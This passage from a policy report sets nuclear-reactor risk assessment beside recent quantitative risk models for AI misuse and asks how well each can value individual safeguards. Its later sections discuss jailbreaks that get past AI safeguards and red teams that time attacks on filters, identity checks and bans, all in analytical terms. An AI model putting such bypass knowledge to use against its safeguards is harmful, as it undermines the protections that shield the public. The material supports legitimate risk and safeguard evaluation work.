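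At the boiling water reactor, routine shutdowns contributed most to the risk of a core melt, and pipe breaks contributed very little. There were about ten shutdowns a year, each with a 1.6 in a million chance that the cooling systems would fail afterward. Together they accounted for roughly 20 core melts per million reactor-years, after the team's rounding.

The team also found that nobody was testing each of the two valves in a row that kept high-pressure water out of pipes too weak to hold it. If one valve stuck open, nobody could tell, and the plant would keep running with only the other for protection. Testing each valve every month would make it about 20 times less likely that both would fail, which would reduce the frequency of the resulting accident from 4 per million reactor-years to 0.2. That reduction is less than a tenth of the total frequency of core melts. But an auditor who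 counted only core melts would have ranked the test far too low, because this accident, which would release radioactivity through a route that bypassed the containment building, dominated the probability of large releases at this plant.

Saul Levine, who ran the study from day to day, used it in 1975 to check the rules then in force. Bartel reports that Levine found some too strict and others inadequate. This was close to a baseline risk audit. It gave the regulator reasons to loosen some rules and tighten others, but little happened at first.

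### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

The study's executive summary compared the risks of reactors favourably with those of aeroplanes, dams and meteorites, and critics in Congress complained that it gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure only that its error bands, about a factor of five in either direction for accident probabilities, were "greatly understated".

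The reviewers blamed thin data, poor statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures. They also found errors that made the risk look higher than it was. For example, the team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident. The reviewers could not tell which errors were larger. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a response from the nuclear industry, set the panel's findings beside those of the Electric Power Research Institute. It argued that the study could have understated risk by a factor of less than four and had most likely overstated it.

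In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. In a statement to Congress, the agency's chairman said the NRC no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable but supported wider use of its method (Hendrie, 1979). Staff could still use the study's figures to compare alternative designs or requirements if they took account of the criticisms, and the NRC told them to pay special attention to checking existing requirements in this way.

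Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, made matters worse. Rasmussen's team had ranked accidents of this kind, small losses of coolant compounded by human error, as important. Lewis and colleagues had complained months earlier that the NRC's research and regulatory staff were not giving them enough priority.

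The accident gave less support to the study's estimate of total core-melt frequency. About 50 reactors were operating when the study appeared. If each had faced a risk of one core melt in 20,000 years, there would have been only about a 1% chance of a core melt among them by March 1979. One accident can't settle whether the estimate was too low, and the Three Mile Island reactor was a different make from the two in the study. Robert Budnitz, one of the reviewers, said decades later that the frequencies were "more or less right". Still, the accident is hard to reconcile with the claim that the study overestimated the risk for the whole fleet.

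The NRC's compromise of using the comparisons but distrusting the total looks sensible in hindsight. When two estimates share a doubtful input, such as how quickly operators react, the error may largely cancel when an analyst compares them, but it remains in the total. However, comparisons are reliable only among accidents the analyst has modelled, and the study's treatment of fires, earthquakes and floods later proved much weaker than its treatment of pipes and pumps.

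### Examining every plant

Two reactors could not represent all the plants in the country. In November 1988 the NRC asked the owner of every operating plant to carry out an Individual Plant Examination, a PRA or similar study of the plant as it stood. The agency's guidance, *Individual Plant Examination* (1989), said the aim was to find weaknesses that could lead to severe accidents and to identify cost-effective improvements. *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*, by Camp, Dingman and colleagues, reviewed 75 submissions covering 108 reactors.

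Owners' estimates of core damage frequency ranged from below one in a million per year to above one in 10,000, although all of the owners operated under the same regulator. *Core damage frequency perspectives for BWR 3/4 and Westinghouse 4-loop plants*, a comparison of two large groups of plants, found wide variation even within each group. Station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power from the grid and the plant's own generators, was an important contributor to core damage frequency in both groups, as were transients, which are disturbances that force a reactor to shut down. Pipe breaks and other losses of coolant were important in only one group.

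Some of this variation reflected real differences between plants. A blackout is less dangerous at a plant with three generators and a reliable grid than at one with two generators on a coast exposed to hurricanes. Camp and colleagues found that the analysts' assumptions also played a significant part, so two identical plants might have received different figures. Even so, a rule on backup power can reduce risk a great deal at one plant and very little at another. An auditor of AI rules should expect similar variation among developers, which an average would hide.

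Most owners did not report serious vulnerabilities, partly because each owner defined "vulnerability" for itself. The examinations still led to many modest fixes. Owners added generators or connected existing ones so that one reactor could draw power from another, found other sources of cooling water, and rewrote the procedures operators follow when equipment fails. A general rule would probably not have produced these changes, because the weak points differed from plant to plant.

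The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning organisation, argued that such studies made plants look safer than they were. The studies covered only damage to the reactor core, not to the used fuel stored in pools nearby, which also contains a lot of radioactive material. The group also objected that the NRC required owners to calculate accident probabilities but set no minimum standards for the calculations. This was a serious defect because the programme let companies assess themselves. Engineering societies later wrote standards for PRA, and the NRC began to rely on them when judging whether an analysis was good enough for a particular decision.

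### How the NRC judges a proposed change

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary of its 1995 policy, the agency would use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) both to remove unnecessary conservatism from its rules and to support new requirements. Existing rules would stay in force until formally changed.

Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, explains how a plant owner can use risk estimates to justify a change to its licence, such as permission to test a pump less often or to keep a generator out of service longer during repairs. The guide uses two quantities. *Core-damage frequency* is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the core. *Large early release frequency* is the expected number of these accidents per reactor-year that also release a lot of radioactivity before people nearby have had time to leave.

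For core damage, the guide divides proposed changes into three regions.

| Increase in core-damage frequency per reactor-year | The plant's existing total | The NRC's usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Need not be known, unless there are signs that it is well above 1 in 10,000 | Considers the change |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Must be below 1 in 10,000 | Considers the change |
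| More than 1 in 100,000 | Any | Does not normally consider the change |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower throughout, and a change has to satisfy both sets.

Suppose a change would add 3 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years. The NRC would consider it at a plant whose present total is 40 per million, but normally not at one whose total is 200 per million. In the terms used earlier, applying the guide means estimating the risk contribution of the requirement the owner wants to relax, then checking it against the current baseline.

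The top row makes the guide usable when the estimate of baseline risk is poor. An owner whose change adds very little risk does not have to calculate the plant's total risk, which is the figure that missing scenarios affect most. But an owner could make fifty such changes, each adding 0.9 per million and each within the top row, and raise the risk by 45 per million. Under the guide, owners should therefore track the cumulative effect of their changes.

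Besides having good numbers, the change must comply with existing regulations unless the owner openly asks for an exemption or a new rule. It must also preserve *defence in depth*, the practice of providing several independent layers of protection so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. A PRA might show that a plant's cooling systems are so reliable that its containment building prevents very little harm. Under the guide, the owner still could not neglect the building, because it is there in case the calculation is wrong about the cooling systems.

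The owner must keep adequate *safety margins*, the gap between the conditions a component is likely to meet and those in which it would fail. Finally, the owner must monitor the effects of the change. If it justified testing pumps less often by assuming that they would stay as reliable as before, it must track their failures and respond if they become more frequent. Only monitoring, of all these requirements, can reveal a mistake in the original estimate.

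The guide therefore uses risk figures as one consideration among several. For decades, the NRC has used measures such as core-damage frequency to inform its decisions without making them formal requirements (White, 2024, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*).

### Rules added, dropped and redirected

The station blackout rule is the clearest case of a rule added partly because of risk estimates. Rasmussen's team had identified blackouts as important in 1975, but Bartel points out that the NRC did not adopt a rule until 1988. By then the agency also had years of records on grid failures and on generators that did not start. The rule requires each plant to show that it can keep the core cooled through a blackout of a specified length and then recover. The length depends on how many generators the plant has, how reliable they are, and how often and for how long the local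 grid is likely to fail, so plants at greater risk have to meet a stricter standard. NRC staff reviewed the rule in 2003 and concluded that it had reduced risk about as much as expected.

In the same year, the NRC dropped its requirement that many plants have hydrogen recombiners, devices that turn hydrogen and oxygen back into water. Overheated fuel reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, which can explode. The recombiners worked slowly because the rule assumed only the modest amounts of hydrogen that a design-basis pipe break would produce. Risk studies indicated that those amounts did not threaten the containment building. A melting core would threaten some containment buildings, but it would produce hydrogen much faster than the recombiners could remove it. The recombiners could therefore make almost no difference to the public's risk even if they passed every inspection.

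The NRC still considered hydrogen a hazard. It kept the requirement to fill certain small containment buildings with nitrogen, so that hydrogen cannot burn there, and the requirement for igniters in some others, which burn the gas off before it builds up. Asking only whether "hydrogen rules" reduced risk would have missed the differences between these measures and others. Auditors had to value each measure separately, against the accidents that could break the containment building.

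A third reform shifted effort from some components to others. Nuclear rules traditionally divided components into "safety-related" ones, which needed special quality checks, testing and paperwork, and the rest. The division was based on the design-basis accidents, so it missed risks that those accidents didn't cover. The South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, used its PRA to argue that many of its safety-related components had little effect on risk. In 2001 the NRC exempted those components from some of the special requirements. In 2004 it offered other plants a similar option through regulation 10 CFR 50.69, which sorts components into four groups.

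| | Important to safety on the new assessment | Of low importance |
|---|---|---|
| Traditionally safety-related | Keeps the special requirements | May follow ordinary industrial practice instead |
| Traditionally not safety-related | Gets additional attention | No additional requirements |

Owners sort the components partly by the importance measures described in the previous section, and a panel of plant experts reviews the results. The panel can catch components that score low only because the PRA leaves out the accidents in which they would be needed.

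The owner must also show that the changes as a whole would increase risk only slightly. One way is to recalculate the total risk assuming that every downgraded component is several times more likely to fail. Checking one valve at a time would show almost no increase in risk, even if the owner had relaxed maintenance on a thousand valves.

### The hazards left out of the models

Each of these reforms depended on the PRA including the accidents that mattered. The early studies concentrated on failures that start inside the plant, such as broken pipes and faulty valves, because engineers had data on those. The studies covered fires, earthquakes and floods, which can damage many systems at once, much less thoroughly.

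Rasmussen's team had judged, without calculating it, that fires were unlikely to cause a large release. Then, in March 1975, a fire burned through electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The team roughly calculated from that one event that fires would cause about 10 core melts per million reactor-years, a fifth of the total from all other causes. They considered this small enough to fall within their margin of error, though it was more than three times their figure for large pipe breaks at the pressurised reactor. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires or earthquakes contributed as little as the study claimed.

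The plant examinations of 1988 repeated part of the omission. According to the abstract of the NRC's *Individual plant examination program*, they covered accidents that began inside the plant, including floods from its own pipes, but not fires. The NRC asked for fires, earthquakes and other external hazards in a second round, which began in 1991. In a set of 28 earthquake analyses from that round, about a fifth of the reactors had an estimated frequency of core damage from earthquakes at least as high as from all internal causes combined. For those reactors, an audit of internal failures alone would have missed at least half the risk. The NRC checked whether the owners' procedures could find serious weaknesses, but did not try to verify the results.

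The 1975 study dismissed tidal waves in a few sentences. The team reasoned that the remaining risk was negligible because designers of coastal plants had to provide for the largest waves they could expect. This assumes that the designers had correctly identified the largest wave, which an auditor would need to check.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and its emergency generators started as intended. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the site, where the owner had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. The water flooded generators, electrical switchgear and batteries, and over the next few days the cores of three reactors melted. The containment structures were filled with nitrogen to keep hydrogen from exploding inside them, but hydrogen leaked out and exploded in the surrounding buildings.

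Analysts had known for decades that a long blackout could melt a core, but they had underestimated how often a single event would cause a blackout and also destroy the backups. In the power-failure calculation for the 1975 plant, the backup had a 0.00015 probability of failing, and operators had a good chance of restoring outside power within an hour. A large enough flood makes both the backup and the attempt to restore power almost certain to fail, so core melts become about as frequent as such floods. A large tsunami had struck the same stretch of coast in the year 869. If a wave that comes once in 1,000 years is certain to melt a plant's core, it alone contributes 1,000 core melts per million reactor-years, compared with 6 from power failures in the earlier calculation. Halving the generators' failure rate would barely change the total.

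Fukushima also showed a limit of assessing one reactor at a time, as most PRAs did when they reported risk per reactor-year. One wave hit several reactors together, and their operators had to share staff, equipment and roads blocked by debris. Three accidents at once are worse than three separate ones because each makes the others harder to control. An AI audit that studied one company's model at a time would have the same problem if attackers used the same new technique against every company's model.

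The NRC responded by telling American plants to reassess their earthquake and flood risks. In 2012 it also ordered them to keep portable pumps, generators and other equipment that could cool the fuel if a plant lost its normal power for a long time. This equipment had to be protected from natural disasters. The order applied whatever the cause of the failure, so a plant that had underestimated the largest wave would still have a spare pump on higher ground.

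## Risk models built for AI and how immature they are

To measure how much each AI safeguard affects risk, as nuclear analysts do for pumps and generators, an auditor needs a risk model with a term for each safeguard and evidence for each term's value. Researchers have begun to build risk models for AI, and four published since 2025 handle safeguards in very different ways.

### Rough bands for a wide range of dangers

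The framework by Wisakanto and colleagues is the broadest. It comes as a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators, and begins with a hazard analysis organised by aspects of the AI system. The assessor looks for ways that harm could arise from the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and what its surroundings allow it to do, such as run code or use other software. This analysis is meant to find dangers that nobody has thought to test for, because current assessments tend to concentrate on a few familiar ones.

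She then traces a risk pathway from each aspect to some harm to society, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, and notes anything that could amplify the damage along the way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how the framework turns a pathway into an estimate. The assessor picks a band for severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a band for likelihood, which she gets by multiplying three probabilities:

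$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse, if it exists}) \times P(\text{harm, if misused})$$

The workbook combines the results for all the pathways into a risk report card. Other documents record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

This formula has no separate term for safeguards. A filter would presumably lower the second probability, and a team that catches misuse early would lower the third, so an auditor could rate a system with and without the safeguard. But each band spans about an order of magnitude, so the two ratings could be the same. Suppose the three probabilities are 50%, 10% and 1% (invented numbers), which makes the chance of harm 1 in 2,000. A filter that prevents half the misuse reduces it to 1 in 4,000. If one band runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, both figures fall inside it, and removing the filter would double the risk without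 changing the rating.

The bands avoid implying more precision than the poor data supports. They are good enough for deciding which dangers deserve a closer look, but too coarse for most decisions about a single rule.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI's researchers attempted a narrower and more precise method, which has six steps. They choose attack scenarios, break each into measurable factors, estimate those factors for a world without AI, pick test scores that indicate how capable an AI system is, ask experts how the factors would change at each score, and combine the answers by simulation. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published results for nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending phishing emails to governments stealing secrets.

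Each scenario is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of quantities joined by arrows, in which the probability of each quantity depends on those with arrows pointing to it. The arrows run from the test scores to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step of the attack, and the damage. An analyst can enter a higher score and see how the estimated losses change. The scores come from Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them.

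The numbers for the arrows came from a *Delphi study*, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss them, and then revise them. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each still had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability, and give a range and a reason for every one. They then did a second round.

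Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too many resources, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, simulate five different cybersecurity specialists answering the same kind of question. They then asked one human expert to look through the answers for implausible values.

The ransomware scenario is the only one that both groups estimated, so it is the only check on replacing humans with simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times as large. Most of the nine results therefore rest on a method that produced a very different total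 from the humans' in the one available comparison.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. This is limited evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The results for the two exceptions, espionage by governments and ransomware against large companies, are also doubtful. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which may be true. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the no-AI baseline, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the expected loss even if nobody thinks AI makes attackers less effective.

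Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results may help with questions of direction and priority, such as which kind of attack defenders should prepare for first.

A more basic problem for an auditor is that the calculation leaves out safeguards, because it assumes attackers have complete access to the AI system. Murray and colleagues say they could add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets such access, but they omitted it because people still find *jailbreaks* (ways of wording requests to get past safeguards) for even the most advanced systems.

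The omission is easy to repair on paper. Let $R_0$ be the risk without AI, $R_1$ the risk if every attacker has full access, and $g$ the share of attackers who get it. If the others do no worse than they would without AI, then:

$$R = R_0 + g(R_1 - R_0), \qquad C = (1-g)(R_1 - R_0)$$

$C$ is the combined contribution of the safeguards. Suppose phishing would cost $100 million a year without AI and $250 million if every attacker had full access. If 80% of attackers get past the safeguards, the safeguards save $30 million a year. If only 20% do, they save $120 million. Murray and colleagues in effect set $g$ to 1, which makes every safeguard's contribution zero by assumption. That doesn't fit the tests cited earlier, in which skilled attackers failed about half the time, and most criminals are presumably less skilled.

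### A number for access

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does include such a factor. It converts companies' danger thresholds, which use different units, to expected harm so that they can be compared on a common scale. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm, OpenAI's refers to what the AI system can do, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no threshold for cyberattacks.

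For each type of attack $j$, they subtract the harm without AI from the harm with it:

$$\Delta H_j = N_{1,j}\,P_{1,j}\,h_{1,j} - N_{0,j}\,P_{0,j}\,h_{0,j}$$

$N$ is the number of attempts a year, $P$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the harm from a success. The label 1 marks the world with AI and 0 the world without it. The model adds up the differences and multiplies the total by a *release-condition scalar*, $s_r$, which represents how exposed the public is under a given form of release. The scalar is 1 for ordinary public access and 2 for open weights, which anyone can download and modify.

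The calculation starts from a no-AI baseline of $500 billion a year in worldwide losses from cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues took this from another research team, which had scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals and compared the results with global spending on security. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report. The $500 billion may include some losses from AI-assisted crime, since criminals were already using AI when the estimate appeared in early 2026. The model would count any such losses twice.

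Anterola and colleagues then worked out the additional harm from Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, under five forms of release.

| Form of release | Exposure compared with public access | Additional harm a year, central estimate | If the baseline is $100 billion or $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion or $271.6 billion |
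| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion or $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60, depending on the attacker | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion or $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09, depending on the attacker | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion or $0.63 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion | Less than $0.01 billion |

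Subtracting the third row from the second gives the filters a risk contribution of $28.6 billion a year. This figure would help a regulator decide whether to keep a rule requiring filters, if she could trust it. But it depends on scalars that Anterola and colleagues describe as uncited priors, meaning their own starting guesses. The filters' contribution would be $6.8 billion if they reduced exposure by 10%, and $54.3 billion if they reduced it by 80%. The last column of the table omits this uncertainty because it varies the baseline and holds the scalars fixed.

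By the paper's own account, its evidence is strongest for the total harm from cybercrime and weakest for the effect of release conditions. An audit, however, depends less on the total harm than on how much a safeguard changes it.

Anterola and colleagues do say what someone would have to measure. They split the scalar into parts:

$$s = A \times C \times T \times D + L$$

$A$ is the share of attackers who can get access, $C$ is how much of the AI system's ability they can use, $T$ is how much work they can do with it, $D$ is the chance that nobody detects them, and $L$ is an allowance for leaks, such as theft of the AI system. Each term corresponds to something a company could test, such as how often its identity checks accept a false document or how often a jailbreak works. Much of this information is scattered among standards bodies and security firms, and some may not be public.

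Anterola and colleagues also estimate how good the safeguards would have to be. To keep the extra harm from public access below $1 billion a year, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its unprotected level. The filters in the table leave it at about 58%. The $1 billion figure comes from a California law, where it refers to damage from a single incident, so they use it only as a rough yardstick for annual harm. Still, a company that claims its vetting is good enough would know what it has to demonstrate.

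Their one strong claim is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year even at the bottom of the baseline's range. This claim also depends heavily on an assumption. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from low-skill crime such as phishing, where they assume that AI increases the number of attempts by 10% to 20%. Under the same assumption, an AI system that had never completed the simulated attack they use to measure advanced hacking skill would still add $49.9 billion. The claim may well be right, but it depends little on the measured abilities of Mythos Preview.

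Anterola and colleagues declined to give a numerical risk estimate for biological weapons. Researchers can use records of past crime to correct at least some bad guesses in the cyber model, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so nobody has observed the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm. Anterola and colleagues could describe how these factors would fit together but could not estimate their values. No available test combined coverage of the whole process from planning to harm, independent validation and room for higher scores. The trials and forecasts in the next section are attempts to supply some of the missing values.

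For AI systems that automate AI research, they abandoned expected harm as a measure because such automation has no precedent. They instead proposed a limit on the pace of progress, which a company would cross if its AI systems improved at five times the earlier rate for at least three months. On their figures, Mythos Preview represented progress at about 2.7 times the earlier rate. A regulator could check such a limit fairly easily, but could not use it to measure how much any safeguard reduces the danger.

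### Measuring safeguards in time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) comes closest to the calculation an audit needs. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one is for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, screens requests and answers with classifiers, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays people to report jailbreaks, and fixes the weaknesses they find.

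The central idea is to measure these safeguards by the time they cost an attacker. The developer pays a *red team*, people hired to get past the safeguards, to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long they take. It then compares three worlds: one without the assistant, one with the assistant but no safeguards, and one with both. In each world the annual risk is:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

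Here $a$ is the number of attempts a year and $D$ is the damage from a success. The function $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. Only $p(t)$ differs between the three worlds. The assistant lets people reach a given chance of success sooner, and the safeguards delay them by the amount of time the red team measured.

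Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 100 attempts a year and anyone who finishes the work has a 5% chance of success. Without AI, the work takes 250 days, and 4% of people persist that long. With the unguarded assistant, it takes 60 days, and 40% persist. Getting past the safeguards adds 90 days, for a total of 150, and 10% persist. The expected number of successes per year is 0.2 without AI, 2 with the unguarded assistant, and 0.5 with the safeguards in place.

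Clymer and colleagues would report an uplift of 0.3 successes a year, which is the residual risk of 0.5 minus the 0.2 that would have occurred anyway. An auditor of the safeguards would use the same model but subtract the residual risk from the pre-mitigation risk of 2, and find that the safeguards prevent 1.5 successes a year.

It can also value some safeguards separately. The imaginary developer does not ban its main red team's accounts. Instead, a second team measures how long a banned user takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the main results. An auditor could leave that time out to value the bans. If bans account for 50 of the 90 days, people would need only 100 days if there were no bans. If 20% of people would persist that long, successes would rise from 0.5 to 1 a year, so the bans prevent 0.5 successes a year.

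Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false, but say the developer can make all of them conservative, so that any errors overstate the assistant's danger. For instance, the red team should be more skilled than the novices it stands in for. This caution suits a developer deciding whether to release an assistant, but not a regulator deciding whether to drop a safeguard. If the red team gets past the safeguards faster than real attackers would, the estimate of residual risk will be too high, and the safeguards will appear to prevent less harm than they do. An auditor needs a best estimate, or at least to know whether the errors overstate or understate the risk.

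The assumption that the number of attempts stays fixed has a similar effect, because it gives the safeguards no credit for deterrence.

Clymer and colleagues do not fill in the model for a real product in the paper, and they call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Much of the evidence in the safety case would be expert judgment. The model also suits only harms that take weeks or months to cause. If a few requests were enough to cause harm, neither the time measurements nor the developer's plan to repair weaknesses after release would offer much protection.

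### Scarce data and substitutes for it

Nuclear engineers could count how often pumps failed to start, but the data on cybercrime are much worse. Companies often conceal attacks to protect their reputations, criminals seldom describe failed attempts, and published figures for the same quantity can differ widely. There are even fewer data on harm that can be traced to AI.

SaferAI's researchers reply that nuclear analysts also relied on expert judgment where records were lacking, and they tried to check whether their own experts were paying attention. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities for a cyberattack without AI, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasoning. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved one person and a subject he knew from experience. Nobody has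 comparable experience of how a more capable AI system would change those probabilities.

The Delphi study gives some reason for caution on that point. One expert gave a value a third the size of the baseline they were supposed to adjust, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for one factor at every level of AI capability. Experts who disagreed with the rest of the group also didn't consistently give wider ranges. The correlation between disagreement and range width varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were far from their colleagues but no less confident.

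Risk models also use test scores as a substitute for how much AI helps criminals in practice. No suitable test existed for tricking people into giving away passwords, so Murray and colleagues used hacking scores as a rough indication. Yet phishing, which depends mostly on such tricks, had the largest estimated increase in risk from current AI of any scenario they modelled.

Anterola and colleagues used a more realistic test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 trials. They therefore put its chance of success against real companies at 60%. When they multiplied experts' probabilities for the separate steps of a similar attack, they got 8.4%. Using the lower figure would reduce their central estimate for public access by about $15 billion. They call the gap between the two figures an open question.

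The argument for using test scores is practical. Trials that compare people with and without AI measure the effect more directly, but they are expensive, their results soon go out of date, and they can't cover government spies or AI systems that don't exist yet. Tests are cheap, and researchers can run the same ones on every new system. This is a good argument for using test scores in forecasts, but it is less persuasive for an audit of current safeguards, which concerns the AI systems people are using now.

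### Errors that occur together

Murray and colleagues' simulation accounts for some of the connections between errors. Each run takes all its values from one expert, so an optimist's low estimates stay together and the results reflect how far the experts disagree. This works well with nine people but less well with five roles played by one AI model, whose answers varied less than the humans' did and may share mistakes.

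Anterola and colleagues add up types of attack as if they were separate, although criminals often use stolen passwords to carry out ransomware attacks. They recognise this and propose a tree of connected events for a later version. They also haven't yet run a simulation, so their result for each baseline is a single figure.

For an auditor, the dependencies between safeguards matter most, since a criminal who can fool an identity check may also be better than average at avoiding detection. Anterola and colleagues reduce this problem by using different scalars for more and less sophisticated attackers. Clymer and colleagues partly avoid it because their red team faces the refusal training and the classifiers at the same time. If one trick defeats both, the team gets through quickly, so the measured time already reflects the common-cause failure.

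### Attackers, defenders and AI systems that change

Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team keep working after release and search the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks, as attackers would, because attackers keep finding and sharing new ones. They also simulated what would happen if someone found a jailbreak that worked on every request. With invented inputs, risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because attackers still needed time to do the work. A developer that could respond within one month would keep risk below that level. A real developer could use the same method to work out how quickly it has to act.

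Defenders also adapt, but Murray and colleagues leave this out, reasoning that attackers probably adopt AI faster. Anterola and colleagues also set the value of defensive uses of AI to zero, then test what happens if AI helps defenders against low-skill crime. If AI cancelled half of the additional harm from such crime, their estimate for public access would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion.

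Because the model leaves out the value of AI to defenders, restricting access can only reduce risk in it, a consequence they do not discuss. In practice, a filter that refuses hacking questions may also turn away an engineer looking for flaws in her own company's software. The model cannot show a filter doing more harm than good, so it could never support relaxing one.

AI systems change faster than researchers can model them, and a Delphi study takes weeks or months of experts' time. SaferAI addresses this by making the experts' work reusable. Once they have estimated the risk at each test score, an analyst can enter a new system's score without consulting them again. But this works only until AI systems solve nearly all of the test's tasks. Murray and colleagues based their estimate for current AI on a system that had solved 55% of Cybench. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, and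 Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as an indicator because it could no longer distinguish between leading systems.

### Dangers outside the models

Combining SaferAI's categories of attacker, target and method gives 560 possible scenarios, most of which are unrealistic or nearly identical. The team modelled nine, favouring kinds of attack that were already common. This made the baseline easier to estimate but left out attacks that only become possible with AI. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely new threats would need a different approach. They see a related problem with attacks that hardly anyone attempts today, because there is no sensible way to scale up from zero.

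Wisakanto and colleagues designed their search through a system's aspects to find such cases, and they advise leaving ample room in the estimates for unforeseen dangers. The search produces a very large number of pathways, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* calls the resulting choice of scenarios potentially overwhelming.

The three models with detailed calculations also cover only deliberate misuse, not accidents or AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. An auditor who relied on them would therefore give a safeguard no credit for preventing either.

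### What explicit numbers can and cannot do

Supporters of these models answer all the objections by arguing that the alternative is worse. If a company says its AI system does not "significantly" increase risk, nobody can test that claim. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If losses then stay the same, everyone can see that something is wrong and look for the cause. Murray and colleagues add that published figures let experts pinpoint where they disagree.

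Existing models already partly support this. Because Anterola and colleagues wrote down both 60% and 8.4%, readers can see that the two estimates of the same quantity are very different. In the comparison of human and simulated experts, the two groups agreed quite well about probabilities but disagreed about numbers of attackers and amounts of money, which shows where to start improving that model. A discussion about whether the risk was "moderate" or "high" would probably have revealed neither problem.

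Once experts have found a disagreement, they still need evidence to settle it. If one thinks AI will double the number of ransomware gangs and another thinks it will have no effect, for example, they need data about gangs. Explicit numbers can also mislead people who never read the caveats, as happened with the summary of the 1975 reactor study.

Regulators came to use that study's comparisons while distrusting its total. In the only AI risk model that attaches dollar figures to different forms of release, however, the comparison is weaker than the total. The total comes from surveys of real victims, but the ratio between filtered and unfiltered access depends almost entirely on scalars that Anterola and colleagues chose themselves. The ratio does not depend on the total, so a better estimate of cybercrime would not improve it.

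A developer could replace some of those guesses fairly soon. It could use the red-team method of Clymer and colleagues to measure how long its filters delay people of different skill levels, then estimate how many would give up. This would give an auditor a measured value for at least part of the term she most needs, though it would leave out accidents, deterrence and the burden the filters place on defenders.

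## Trials and expert forecasts of what biological safeguards are worth

There have been few biological attacks, so researchers have looked for other evidence of how much AI increases the risk and safeguards reduce it. Some gave novices access to a laboratory and measured how much AI helped them, while others asked experts to forecast the risk of an epidemic with and without certain safeguards.

### A laboratory trial with the safeguards off

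In early 2025, AI models began to beat specialists on written tests of biology. Luca Righetti (METR, 2026) writes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner with such a model could do the physical lab work. Righetti and the research non-profit Active Site tested this in a randomised trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026).

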